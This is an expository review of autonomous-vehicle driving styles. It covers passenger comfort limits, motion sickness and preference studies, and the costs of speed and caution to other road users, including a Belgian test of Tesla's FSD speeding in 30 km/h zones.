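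Published limits for jerk are also hard to compare, because researchers smooth their measurements differently. If a car's acceleration rises by 1 m/s² within a tenth of a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³, but averaging the acceleration over one second first reduces the measured jerk to about 1 m/s³. A 1976 American survey of public transport concluded that passengers were unlikely to accept more than 2.94 m/s³, while a Swedish rail study put the 50% comfort threshold for sideways jerk at 0.6 m/s³. The Swedish figure comes from heavily filtered data, so the jerk passengers actually felt may have been much higher.

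### A comfort envelope with five limits

Engineers often combine such findings into a comfort envelope, a set of upper limits on acceleration and jerk within which they treat a ride as comfortable. In *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar*, Bae, Moon and colleagues (2020) define one with five limits, which they can adjust for different passengers. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the limits.

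| | Public transport | Normal (road test) | Aggressive (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 0.9 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| Braking | 0.9 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.9 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 0.6 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s³ |
| Lateral jerk | 0.6 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s³ |
| Time lost per stop from 50 km/h | 16.9 s | 24.1 s | 7.5 s |
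| Top speed in a 15-metre bend | 13 km/h | 17 km/h | 26 km/h |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that the three profiles are based on different kinds of data. The public-transport profile comes from measurements of when freestanding passengers lose their balance. *Toward a Comfortable Driving Experience for a Self-Driving Shuttle Bus* (Bae, Moon and Seo, 2019) uses the same five numbers for a shuttle, where passengers may well be standing.

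The normal profile uses thresholds for seated people, and the aggressive profile uses the extremes of observed human driving, which passengers may have found uncomfortable. The aggressive profile allows a lateral acceleration of 3.5 m/s², almost twice the level at which the simulator ratings reach "Terrible". A policy that stays within the aggressive profile avoids driving that hardly any human would choose, but it may still give an uncomfortable ride.

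Profiles with the same name can also have different limits. In the road test, the normal profile allowed less acceleration and braking than the public-transport one, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues draw the three profiles so that each lies strictly inside the next. Their normal profile must therefore have looser limits than the one in the road test, and results obtained with one do not carry over to the other.

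In a simulation by Bae and colleagues, a lap of their course took 274 seconds with the cautious profile, which has the public-transport limits, and 145 seconds with the aggressive one. This 47% reduction is close to what one would expect if bends limited the speed for nearly the whole lap. The top speed in a bend rises with the square root of the lateral limit, so raising that limit from 0.9 to 3.5 m/s² would cut the time by 49%. Most trips, however, are largely on straight roads. On the 8-kilometre city trip with ten stops, the looser limits on speeding up, braking and longitudinal jerk would save about 94 seconds, or 13%.

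### Motion sickness

A limit on acceleration or jerk applies to a single moment, whereas motion sickness builds up over minutes. It comes mainly from slow oscillation at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 hertz, or one full swing every 2 to 10 seconds. Stop-and-go traffic and winding roads produce such swings. The usual explanation is that people feel sick when the movement their inner ear senses conflicts with what they see and expect.

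The page moves with the car, so a passenger who is reading sees something still while their inner ear senses every bend. This conflict lasts for most of the ride. The passenger also can't see the next bend coming, so they can't prepare for it. This is a problem for autonomous vehicles because time to read or work is one of their main attractions.

Keeping jerk low does little to prevent motion sickness. At 0.2 hertz, an acceleration that swings between +0.48 and −0.48 m/s² has a peak jerk of only 0.6 m/s³. This stays within even the public-transport profile, but the frequency is in the middle of the range that causes sickness. No single swing feels unpleasant, but a passenger who reads for 20 minutes during this motion may well become ill.

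The international standard ISO 2631-1, on how people respond to vibration, measures this build-up with a motion sickness dose value. Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers*, give the formula as

dose = √( ∫ a_w(t)² dt ), taken from the start of the ride to its end

Here a_w is the acceleration in one direction, filtered to keep mainly the slow oscillations. Doubling the acceleration doubles the dose, while doubling the duration increases it by only 41%. The gentle swing at 0.2 hertz produces a dose of about 6 m/s^1.5 in five minutes and 12 in twenty.

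Under the standard, the percentage of people expected to vomit from vertical motion is about a third of the dose, so a dose of 12 corresponds to 4%. Many more would feel unwell without vomiting. But Asua and colleagues point out that the standard includes guidance on interpreting the dose only for vertical motion, the kind ships produce. In their measurements in cars, longitudinal and lateral acceleration contributed far more to discomfort than vertical acceleration. They also describe work by the vibration researcher Michael Griffin, who found that the standard's filter may not be the best for predicting motion sickness and proposed another. The dose is useful for comparing two rides on the same road, but it poorly predicts how many car passengers will be sick.

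### Sickness against travel time

According to the dose formula, driving faster on a winding road makes passengers sicker, even though it exposes them to the motion for less time. Driving 10% faster increases the lateral acceleration by 21% and shortens the exposure by 9%. Leaving the filter aside, the dose grows with speed to the power of 1.5, so it rises by 15%.

The same reasoning applies to stops. If a car accelerates and brakes twice as hard, each manoeuvre takes half as long, and the dose rises by 41%.

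| Change in acceleration and braking | Time saved per stop from 50 km/h | Increase in dose |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 m/s² | 6.9 s | 41% |
| From 2 to 3 m/s² | 2.3 s | 22% |

The percentage increase in dose per second saved is more than 1.5 times as large for the second step as for the first. A passenger prone to sickness therefore has good reason to accept the first step at most.

Lane changes involve an even steeper trade-off between time and sickness. Cutting the duration from 8.1 to 3.6 seconds makes the dose 3.4 times as large. Because the squares of the doses add, 11 slow lane changes give a passenger about the same total dose as one quick one. A car that overtakes often can avoid much of the sickness by changing lanes gradually, with little effect on arrival time.

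Driving styles on real roads differ enough to affect passenger comfort. Asua and colleagues had three drivers take two cars around a 26-kilometre route near Bilbao and recorded the accelerations with a smartphone. One driver covered a hilly 5.2-kilometre stretch with many bends in 300 seconds, with noticeably more abrupt sideways movements than a calmer driver. At the average speed for that stretch, 44.6 km/h, it takes 420 seconds. The fast driver therefore saved two minutes but, by the rule for winding roads, gave passengers about 1.7 times the lateral dose they would receive at the average speed.

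Calculations like these assume that the car follows the same path and speeds up everywhere. A planner can do better by slowing the car only where the dose is greatest. The usual method is optimal control, in which a computer searches for the motion that minimizes a quantity such as travel time plus a weight times the sickness. Repeating the search with different weights traces a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which neither travel time nor sickness can be reduced without increasing the other.

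*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that weighs sickness against speed instead of total travel time. The simulated car plans 10 seconds ahead and revises the plan every quarter of a second. The method penalizes slow driving, acceleration and predicted sickness separately, and adds a fixed penalty for collision risk. Its sickness model tracks how sickness builds up over time and accounts for the passenger's susceptibility and whether they are looking inside the car, looking outside or closing their eyes.

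The model predicts sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and the penalty rises sharply as the predicted score approaches 1. With equal weights, going from 0.75 to 1 adds as much penalty as slowing from 90 km/h to about 12 km/h. A controller with this penalty will give up almost any amount of speed to avoid the first noticeable symptoms, but gains much less from slowing down once they have begun.

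The researchers tested the controller on three invented passengers. Alice cares only about speed. Bob gains one point for each extra metre per second and loses four for each step on the sickness scale, so he would give up 14 km/h to avoid one step. Zoey enjoys speed until her sickness reaches 1, and then her score drops sharply. Each passenger was tested with low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, and adjusting the weights to the passenger improved the average score in seven of the nine cases.

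These results show that one controller can balance motion sickness against travel time differently for different people. They don't show how much sickness a real passenger would accept to save a minute, because the researchers chose how to weigh the two. Each run also lasted at most 60 seconds, while motion sickness takes minutes to develop, and the highway was straight, so the tests didn't include bends.

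### From the laboratory to a real trip

Averaging over a trip can hide its worst manoeuvre. ISO 2631 also grades general comfort, using a filtered root-mean-square average of the acceleration. A ride below 0.315 m/s² is "not uncomfortable", and one above 2.0 m/s² is "extremely uncomfortable". If a car brakes at 3 m/s² for 4 seconds during an otherwise smooth 20-minute ride, the average is only 0.17 m/s² even without the filter, so the ride gets the best grade although the passenger was thrown against the belt.

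De Winkel and colleagues found that this kind of average predicted ratings poorly even for single pulses. It explained 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while their own model, which uses peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape, explained 75%. However, their model has no term for repetition, so it cannot predict whether the tenth hard brake feels worse than the first.

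Su and Jia (2024), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured discomfort over whole journeys. Twenty people rode in a moving simulator through 27 trips of three to five minutes and pressed a button harder the more uncomfortable they felt. This method can show which moment of a trip bothers people, and it includes traffic and a view of the road. But it does not separate discomfort caused by the car's motion from discomfort caused by nearby traffic.

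In that experiment, the "Gentle" style cruised more slowly and overtook less often than the "Normal" one, but it completed its turns and lane changes more quickly. If passengers had disliked the gentle style, the cause could have been its sideways motion, in which case driving even more slowly on straight roads would not have helped.

Both simulator studies used small groups of mostly young adults. Su and Jia's participants were 22 to 38 years old, and those of de Winkel and colleagues wore a neck collar as well as a belt. Neither group can represent an older passenger with a stiff neck or a child who is easily carsick. Even among the young adults, sensitivity varied widely. In the middle half of the group, the effect of an extra 1 m/s² differed by about one label on the seven-label scale. A limit that suits the typical participant will be too loose for some passengers and will slow the trip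 for others with no benefit to them.

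## Which driving styles do passengers prefer?

Passengers experience a driving style as a whole, in traffic, and they judge the car's decisions as well as its motion. Most experiments that tested whether a car should copy its passenger's own driving style found that people prefer a car that drives somewhat more gently than they do, even though people who follow closely and brake late presumably don't mind it when they are at the wheel.

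### Riding with a copy of yourself

The most direct test is to let people ride with a recording of their own driving without telling them whose it is. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) did this with 15 students. The students first drove a 15-kilometre route in a simulator with a projection screen and a steering wheel. In a later session, they rode parts of the route as passengers in four styles: their own, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

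Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four driving tasks. Overall, the styles they preferred were more defensive than their own, in that the car kept farther from others and approached junctions more slowly. If there were no real difference, one this large would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. The evidence is weaker than that sounds, though, because the calculation treats about 60 choices as independent when only 15 people made them.

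The preference also depended on the manoeuvre. It was clear when the car had to change lanes in front of fast traffic and when it stopped at a red light and then turned left, but not when it turned right on green. In a simpler lane change around a slowing car, the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving, because several of them had left more room than even the defensive car did.

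The students were poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student, during a replay of their own driving, said the car left "a lot of room, more than I would have". If asked whether they wanted a car that drives like them, most of these students would probably have said yes, but a car that copied their driving would have given many of them a style they liked less.

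A survey can reach far more people, but they have to imagine the ride. For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive, then scored the aggressiveness of each from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 for people's own driving and 0.38 for the car, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. With six scored questions, that is little more than one answer moving by one step, for example from driving more than 5 miles per hour over the limit to driving at about the limit.

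Craig and Nojoumian also conclude that people who trust the technology want a car that drives just as they do. Their evidence is that the two scores did not differ significantly in this group. But the group was only part of the sample, and a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller group. To support the conclusion, they would need to show that the gap between the scores is smaller for people who trust the technology than for people who don't, and they don't report that comparison.

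The men in the survey wanted a more aggressive car than the women did, with average scores of 0.44 and 0.34. The men's own driving scored only 0.03 higher than the women's, so most of the difference must have another cause, though Craig and Nojoumian attribute it to the men's more aggressive driving. Knowing exactly how someone drives would therefore still leave much of their preference unexplained.

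In *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles*, Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues (2016) tested preferences on real roads, using a car that only appeared to drive itself. They recruited both assertive and defensive drivers as passengers and compared a defensive style, an assertive style and one with the accelerations of light rail. The passengers preferred the defensive style, although their preferences varied with their own driving style. The researchers concluded that assertive drivers may not want an assertive car. Since passengers preferred the defensive style to the light-rail one, the train-like ride that Le Vine and colleagues simulated may not be what car passengers like best.

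One likely reason for these results is that passengers don't decide when the car brakes, so they can't brace in advance as a driver can. Basu and colleagues cite research from 1999 in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control.

### When the car is gentler than its passenger

A car can also be too gentle for someone who drives fast. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, studied 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance. The participants first drove a 71-kilometre motorway route near Stuttgart themselves. Later they rode the route in the passenger seat of a car that kept to the speed limits, never exceeded 130 km/h and followed other cars at a time gap of one to two seconds. The car's assistance systems did about three quarters of the driving,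 and a safety driver did the rest.

During the ride, the passengers rated 2,544 situations on a scale from −3 (very uncomfortable) to +3 (very comfortable). The 23 people who drove about as defensively as the car gave an average rating of 2.26. The 19 who drove more aggressively found it slightly less comfortable, with an average of 1.83. Safety ratings showed no such relationship with the passengers' own driving style.

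The researchers compared two groups of people in the same car and did not give anyone a ride in a more aggressive one, so this result may not contradict the earlier studies. The faster drivers might have rated a copy of their own driving higher or lower than 1.83, and they may also give lower ratings in general. The difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations, and both groups were comfortable most of the time. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 named the car's defensive style as one they would want in an automated car.

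Vasile and colleagues suggest that defensive drivers may already have been as comfortable as they could be, while the car was too cautious for some of the others. That would fit the simulator results. A driver might enjoy a style slightly gentler than their own but dislike a much gentler one.

On the way back from their first drive, the participants had to drive the way they would like an automated car to drive. They drove almost exactly as before, with an average aggressiveness of 0.36 instead of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have wanted their own style, or they may have found it hard to demonstrate a ride they would enjoy as passengers while they were busy driving. Basu and colleagues expected this difficulty and warn that developers can't rely on people's own driving to learn how those people want a car to drive.

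The participants seem to have noticed that a ride feels different from the passenger seat. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), they rated their own driving 2.6 but guessed that a passenger would rate it 2.9.

Another method is to let people adjust the car while it drives. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) had 14 people drive along a simulated motorway in a Volkswagen Golf cabin on a moving platform. The participants then rode along the same motorway, with a touchscreen for changing settings such as the following distance and the sideways acceleration in lane changes. With their final settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept longer time gaps and stayed closer to the middle of its lane.

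Part of this difference may not reflect a choice, because a computer holds its lane and speed more steadily than a person in an unfamiliar simulator, whatever the settings. The slower speeds and longer gaps are better evidence of what people wanted. They agree with the results from recordings, even though these participants knew they were choosing a style and could try out its effects.

The evidence on how age affects passengers' preferences is mixed, so it gives developers little basis for setting the driving style by a passenger's age. Vasile and colleagues describe three experiments. In one, both younger and older people preferred the way a younger driver drove. In another, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and disliked their own the most. In the third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one.

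### Bends, rain and oncoming lorries

The studies so far mainly varied speeds, distances and braking. Haselberger and colleagues instead studied how a car takes bends on a country road. The 32 people who completed the simulator study rode along a five-kilometre road with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries. The car drove in a passive style, a sporty style and a "rail" style that stayed in the middle of the lane, and it also replayed each person's own recorded steering. After each ride, they rated statements about the car from 1 to 5.

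| Style | Limit on lateral acceleration | Trust in the system | Judges situations well | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.9 m/s² | 3.95 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Rail | 4.7 m/s² | 3.89 | 3.94 | 4.16 |
| Own steering | – | 3.55 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Sporty | 5.7 m/s² | 3.04 | 3.25 | 3.48 |

People trusted the passive style about 0.4 standard deviations more than their own steering, and much more than the sporty style. The comparison with their own steering may be unfair because they had only 15 minutes to practise in the simulator before the researchers secretly recorded them, and the recording included any clumsy corrections. They may have disliked their lack of skill in the simulator, and a car could keep their style without the clumsy corrections.

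The passive style was also far from gentle by other standards. Its limit of 3.9 m/s² is higher than the 3.5 m/s² in the aggressive comfort envelope of Bae and colleagues. Haselberger and colleagues took this limit from the calmer end of the range they had measured among human drivers on country roads. Their result therefore supports the calmer end of normal driving, but does not show that people would like an even gentler ride.

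Some of what people liked about the passive style doesn't make the trip longer. With this style, the car moved about 20 centimetres to the right when an oncoming vehicle passed, as many human drivers do, while with the rail style it kept its position in the lane. This may be why people rated the passive style better at judging situations, although they trusted the two about equally. However, the styles also differed in how fast they took bends, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of moving aside.

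Rain lowered the sporty style's rating for judging situations from 3.47 in clear weather to 3.03, although the car drove at the same speeds in both conditions. A style that suits a passenger in clear weather may therefore feel careless in rain unless the car adapts to the weather.

### The same braking with someone in the way

Traffic changes how acceleration and braking feel. In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen describes an experiment with 20 participants in a real autonomous vehicle. The researchers varied the acceleration, the jerk and the distance to a vehicle ahead across four kinds of event. They measured heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active, and asked the passengers how comfortable and anxious they felt.

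A vehicle ahead raised all the bodily responses, more so when it was close. It also amplified the effect of acceleration and jerk. Responses were stronger when the car stopped than when it kept moving. This makes sense if passengers see hard braking behind another car as a possible crash, but the same braking on an empty road as merely abrupt.

Leaving a longer gap to the car ahead may make passengers more comfortable while adding little delay, usually far less than braking more gently at every stop. If the longer gap makes brisk braking easier to tolerate, passengers can keep most of the time that brisk braking saves.

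A pedestrian can have a similar effect to a vehicle ahead. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people rode in a moving simulator round a right-hand bend to a stop sign. The car drove in either a calm or a dynamic style, and a pedestrian either crossed at the sign or did not appear. Participants experienced each of the four combinations twice and used a knob to rate their comfort continuously from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

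The pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort in the calm style, but in the dynamic style comfort fell about twice as far with the pedestrian as without. This is a statistical interaction, because the pedestrian's effect depended on the driving style. The car accelerated and braked the same way with and without the pedestrian, apart from the time it stood still, so its motion can't explain the difference. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute it to the consequences of failing to stop, which are much worse when someone is crossing.

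Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it braked in good time for the pedestrian. Everyone could tell the calm style from the dynamic one when the pedestrian was there, but seven of the 32 got it wrong in the later runs without a pedestrian.

If this result holds on real roads, a car could brake gently where people are crossing and more briskly elsewhere. On a trip with ten stops, two of them for pedestrians, braking and pulling away at 1 instead of 2 m/s² would add about 14 seconds if the car did so only at those two stops, and about 70 seconds if it did so at all ten.

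A false warning may have exaggerated the effect. Before the last four runs, the researchers told participants that the car might hit a pedestrian, and one participant objected that this had made the dynamic style seem more aggressive.

A test with a real car found no such effect, but it made a different comparison. For *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, Scharringa (2025) analysed rides by 32 people on a test track in Germany, where a professional driver acted as the automated system. Passengers' comfort and safety ratings did not differ significantly according to whether a pedestrian crossed or stood still, whereas the simulator study compared a crossing pedestrian with an empty road. A person waiting at the roadside might step out, so passengers may already have been uneasy before anyone crossed.

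The passengers on the track also felt safer and more comfortable in situations with pedestrians than in those with another vehicle, such as a car cutting in. This fits the strong responses to a vehicle ahead in Dillen's experiment. The laps always alternated between calm and aggressive driving, starting with calm, so if passengers relaxed or grew tired over the four laps, that change would be mixed with the effect of driving style.

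Bodily signals are a rough guide to these feelings. Scharringa could tell calm from aggressive driving with 89% accuracy from skin conductance alone, but within either style, skin conductance was almost unrelated to how comfortable people said they were. Facial expressions were even less useful in the simulator. Van Elburg and colleagues could analyse the expressions of 24 people during the most uncomfortable ride. Fifteen showed no reaction and eight of the other nine looked happy, so a system that monitored passengers by camera might misclassify their discomfort as enjoyment.

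### Stopping at junctions and choosing a lane

Passengers also disagree about decisions that have little to do with how hard the car accelerates. *Warwick trial compares autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Symonds, 2019) describes a University of Warwick experiment in which 43 volunteers rode in small people movers through a warehouse laid out like a pedestrian area. Half had four rides in a "machine-like" style and half had four in a "human-like" style.

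The human-like vehicle stopped at every junction and edged forward, as a driver would to see round the corner. The machine-like vehicle used its sensors and messages from other vehicles to decide whether to stop. It drove straight through if the way was clear and stopped if another vehicle had right of way, even when its passengers could not yet see that vehicle.

Passengers disagreed about which driving style was better. Some liked that the machine-like vehicle gave way to traffic they couldn't see. Others worried when it failed to stop, and one was concerned about vulnerable road users. *Driving Style*, the researchers' paper on the trial, quotes a passenger who knew that nothing was coming but still remarked that "it didn't stop, it just went". But some passengers in the human-like vehicle thought that stopping everywhere wasted its abilities and found its lack of assertiveness frustrating.

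Average trust was nearly the same for the two styles, and the machine-like style's slight lead shrank over the four rides. The differences between the styles may still have mattered, because passengers preferred the machine-like vehicle's smoother changes of speed but complained more about its sharp turns, and these reactions may have cancelled out. A vehicle could combine the smoother speed changes with gentler turns, but neither group rode in one that did.

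Passengers in Vasile and colleagues' motorway study disagreed in similar ways. Those who did not choose the car's style as one they would want rated the comfort of its lane choice −1.2 on average, compared with +0.2 among those who did. Some wanted the car to move left and go faster. Others wanted it to move back to the right, as German law requires, or to make room for a car that might cut in. The researchers compared 43 kinds of situation, so a few differences would appear by chance, but the difference in lane-choice ratings was the clearest.

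The two groups also disagreed about overtaking on the right, which German law allows only under certain conditions that the car always met. People who liked the car's style rated the manoeuvre's safety at 2.6 on average, and the others rated it at 0.5. Most participants did not know the rules, so some may have thought the car was breaking the law. A short explanation on a screen might have reassured them, but gentler steering would not have.

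### Longer rides, regular passengers and appointments

Many of these rides were too short to show how people would feel at the end of a commute. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the two motorway tasks took about four minutes in each style and the two city tasks took less than two. Motion sickness has little time to develop in such short rides, so passengers may rate a brisk style higher than they would on a half-hour trip. The simulator also did not move, so the students could see hard braking but not feel it. Both problems would tend to make aggressive driving look better than it is, but the students still leaned towards defensive driving.

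Rides with a hidden driver or safety driver expose participants to realistic forces, but a person can't repeat a ride exactly, and other traffic changes from one ride to the next. On the motorway, participants could see the safety driver beside them. Vasile and colleagues told them to ignore the driver, but accept that the driver's presence may have made them feel safer. The same style might worry passengers more if the driver's seat were empty.

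The choice of participants may also affect the results. The Mercedes-Benz employees liked technology and already had a fairly positive attitude to automated driving. In the survey by Craig and Nojoumian, people who distrusted self-driving cars wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did. Experiments that attract enthusiasts could therefore underestimate how many people want a gentle ride.

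However, passengers may come to accept a brisker style as they get used to automated cars. In the Warwick trial, trust in both styles grew with every ride. On the motorway, average trust in automated systems rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after a single ride. In the pedestrian experiment, most of the people who had shown a facial reaction showed a weaker one or none the second time, but their comfort ratings stayed much the same. Surprise seems to wear off sooner than discomfort, although two repetitions in one session are weak evidence of how passengers would react after months of regular use.

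A bigger problem for balancing comfort against delay is that a gentler ride usually had no downside for the participants. Basu et al., Vasile et al. and Shah et al. gave their passengers no appointment to keep and did not tell them how much longer a gentler ride would take. Some of the motorway passengers still wanted to go faster, and more might have if they had been on their way to a meeting.

Comfort ratings can't show how much delay a passenger would accept, because there is no way to convert half a point on a seven-point scale into seconds.

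Researchers could measure how much delay passengers will accept for comfort by offering them a choice between a gentle ride and a brisk one, showing both arrival times, and varying the difference between them. A passenger who chooses the gentle ride when it takes 30 seconds longer, but not when it takes 60 seconds longer, values the extra comfort at between 30 and 60 seconds of delay. Commercial robotaxis would suit this experiment because their passengers have real appointments and many ride often enough for the novelty to wear off.

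## What does the choice of style cost other road users?

A passenger who chooses between a gentle and a brisk ride weighs their own comfort against their arrival time. The choice also affects pedestrians and the drivers behind, who have no say in it. A fast style can raise their risk of injury, while a hesitant one can delay them or make a rear-end collision more likely.

### Speed and injury crashes

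The usual rule for how speed affects crashes is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed from changes in speed limits. If the average speed on a road changes from v₀ to v₁, the number of crashes changes by a factor of

(v₁/v₀)^k

where k is about 2 for crashes that injure someone and about 4 for crashes that kill someone. Raising the average speed from 50 to 55 km/h would therefore cause 21% more injury crashes and 46% more fatal ones. In 2009 the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik reanalysed the evidence and found lower exponents for urban roads, about 1.2 and 2.6, although the second is very uncertain. With these, the increases are 12% and 28%. On the eight-kilometre city trip, the same change in cruising speed saves the passenger 45 seconds.

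The model uses the average speed of all traffic, so a few fast cars have little effect on the total number of crashes. If one car in ten drives 10% faster, the average speed rises by 1%, and under Nilsson's exponents, injury crashes rise by 2% and fatal crashes by 4%.

These estimates are based on human drivers. An automated car may react faster, but it still needs room to brake. Suppose a child steps out 19 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, it stops just in time, but at 55 km/h it is still moving at 26 km/h when it hits the child.

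### Room to brake behind another car

A short time gap saves the passenger about a second, but it uses up the margin for an emergency stop. If two cars travel at the same speed v, the car behind can avoid a collision only if its time gap is at least

reaction time + (v/2)(1/b − 1/B)

where b is the hardest it can brake and B, which is at least as large, is how hard the car ahead brakes. With equally good brakes, the second term disappears and the gap only has to cover the reaction time. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the car behind can manage only 6, a car that reacts in half a second needs a gap of about 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h. Worn tyres or a heavy load could therefore make a gap of one second too short on a motorway.

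A longer gap also allows gentler braking in ordinary traffic. When the car ahead brakes from 50 km/h to a standstill at 3 m/s², an automated car with a 2-second gap can stop behind it at 1.8 m/s², while one with a 1-second gap needs 2.5 m/s². Harder braking by the automated car also forces the driver behind to brake harder, and that driver probably reacts more slowly than the automated car.

### Tesla's system in Belgian 30 km/h zones

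The general speed limit in Brussels is 30 km/h, with 20 km/h in residential "home zones" and 50 or 70 km/h on some major roads, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, keeps to speed limits in Brussels and nearby towns. The group drove a Model 3 for about 400 kilometres over three days in July 2026 and published its report on 24 September.

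Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches of road in 30 km/h zones and in 5 of 12 home zones. The group's summary, johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), gives an average speed of 44 km/h for the stretches where the car broke the 30 km/h limit. Carscoops explains that this is the average of the highest speeds on those stretches, so the car probably drove more slowly for much of the way.

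Even a brief burst at 44 km/h matters if someone steps into the road. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops within 8.5 metres, while one travelling at 44 km/h is still moving at 38 km/h after that distance. The group also cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30. Driving 500 metres at 44 km/h instead of 30 would save the passenger 19 seconds.

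Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, but the car repeatedly tried to, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. The car did not show the correct 30 km/h limit on any of the six cycle streets tested, according to the report, as quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*.

Carscoops reports that the car was in Standard mode and that the speed offset, which lets it exceed the limit, was set to zero, so the driver had not asked for an aggressive style. The screen showed too high a limit on about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, sometimes going back to 50 after the car had recognised a 30 km/h sign. Much of the speeding therefore looks like a fault in how the system determines the limit, which a calmer setting might not fix. The wrong display also makes the error harder for the supervising driver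 to notice.

The same car generally gave way to pedestrians and cyclists and drove courteously around them, so its behaviour at crossings was a poor predictor of its speed between crossings.

The test covered one car, one software version and a selection of roads, and the group that ran it campaigns on the issue. Even if the 29 stretches had been a random sample, the true share of stretches on which the car speeds could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The failures in Belgium are on video, though, and a researcher who spent 100 days with the system in Australia found that it also struggled with time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones (University of Queensland, 2026).

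Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to the news agency's story in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, which first approved the system in Europe, said it would consider the report in its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD a learning system and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible".

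### Tesla's case for matching the traffic

Tesla has argued that its cars should sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep pace with other traffic. Its *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, includes 708 randomly chosen European driving samples in which the system exceeded the limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic.

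This is reasonable evidence that the car rarely outpaces other traffic when it exceeds the limit it has detected. But if the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, driving at 44 does not exceed the detected limit, so the sample would miss errors like those in Brussels. A quiet residential street may also have no traffic to match, and johanna.be measured higher speeds where traffic flowed freely. Where other drivers are speeding, a car that speeds with them helps keep the average speed high, and in the power model the average speed determines the number of crashes.

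Tesla's crash figures are more favourable. On local streets, cars using FSD had 40% fewer major collisions per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. On larger urban roads, they had 69% fewer. The company acknowledges that it could not fully account for traffic density, weather or time of day, so drivers may have used the system in easier conditions. The figures also describe the system with a human supervisor, who may have prevented some crashes.

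BRF's *Autonomes Fahren* reports a much larger benefit, a crash risk almost ten times lower off the motorway, based on data that the Flemish transport minister requested from Tesla. Tesla's own collection shows a reduction that large off the motorway only on the larger urban roads, and only compared with cars without active safety features. Much of the tenfold difference may therefore come from features that human-driven cars can also have.

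### What caution costs the traffic behind

A very cautious car can also harm others by taking up more of the road's capacity. Le Vine and colleagues found this at a junction, where cars that accelerated like trains increased congestion, and the same thing happens along an open lane. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 50 km/h, the number that can pass a point in an hour is

3,600 / (average time gap + 0.36)

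because each car takes 0.36 seconds to cover its own length. The table assumes that human drivers keep the average highway gap of 1.4 seconds.

| Gap kept by the automated cars | 20% of cars automated | 50% of cars automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 2,140 cars an hour | 2,310 cars an hour |
| 1.4 s, as human drivers | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 2.0 s | 1,910 | 1,750 |
| 3.0 s | 1,730 | 1,410 |

Keeping a 3-second gap instead of a 1.4-second one delays the passenger by only 1.6 seconds, but it can delay other drivers much more when the road is busy. Suppose 1,900 cars an hour want to use a lane and a fifth of them keep 3-second gaps. The lane can then carry only 1,730 cars an hour, so after an hour 170 cars are queuing, and the last of them waits about six minutes. On an empty road, the longer gap delays nobody.

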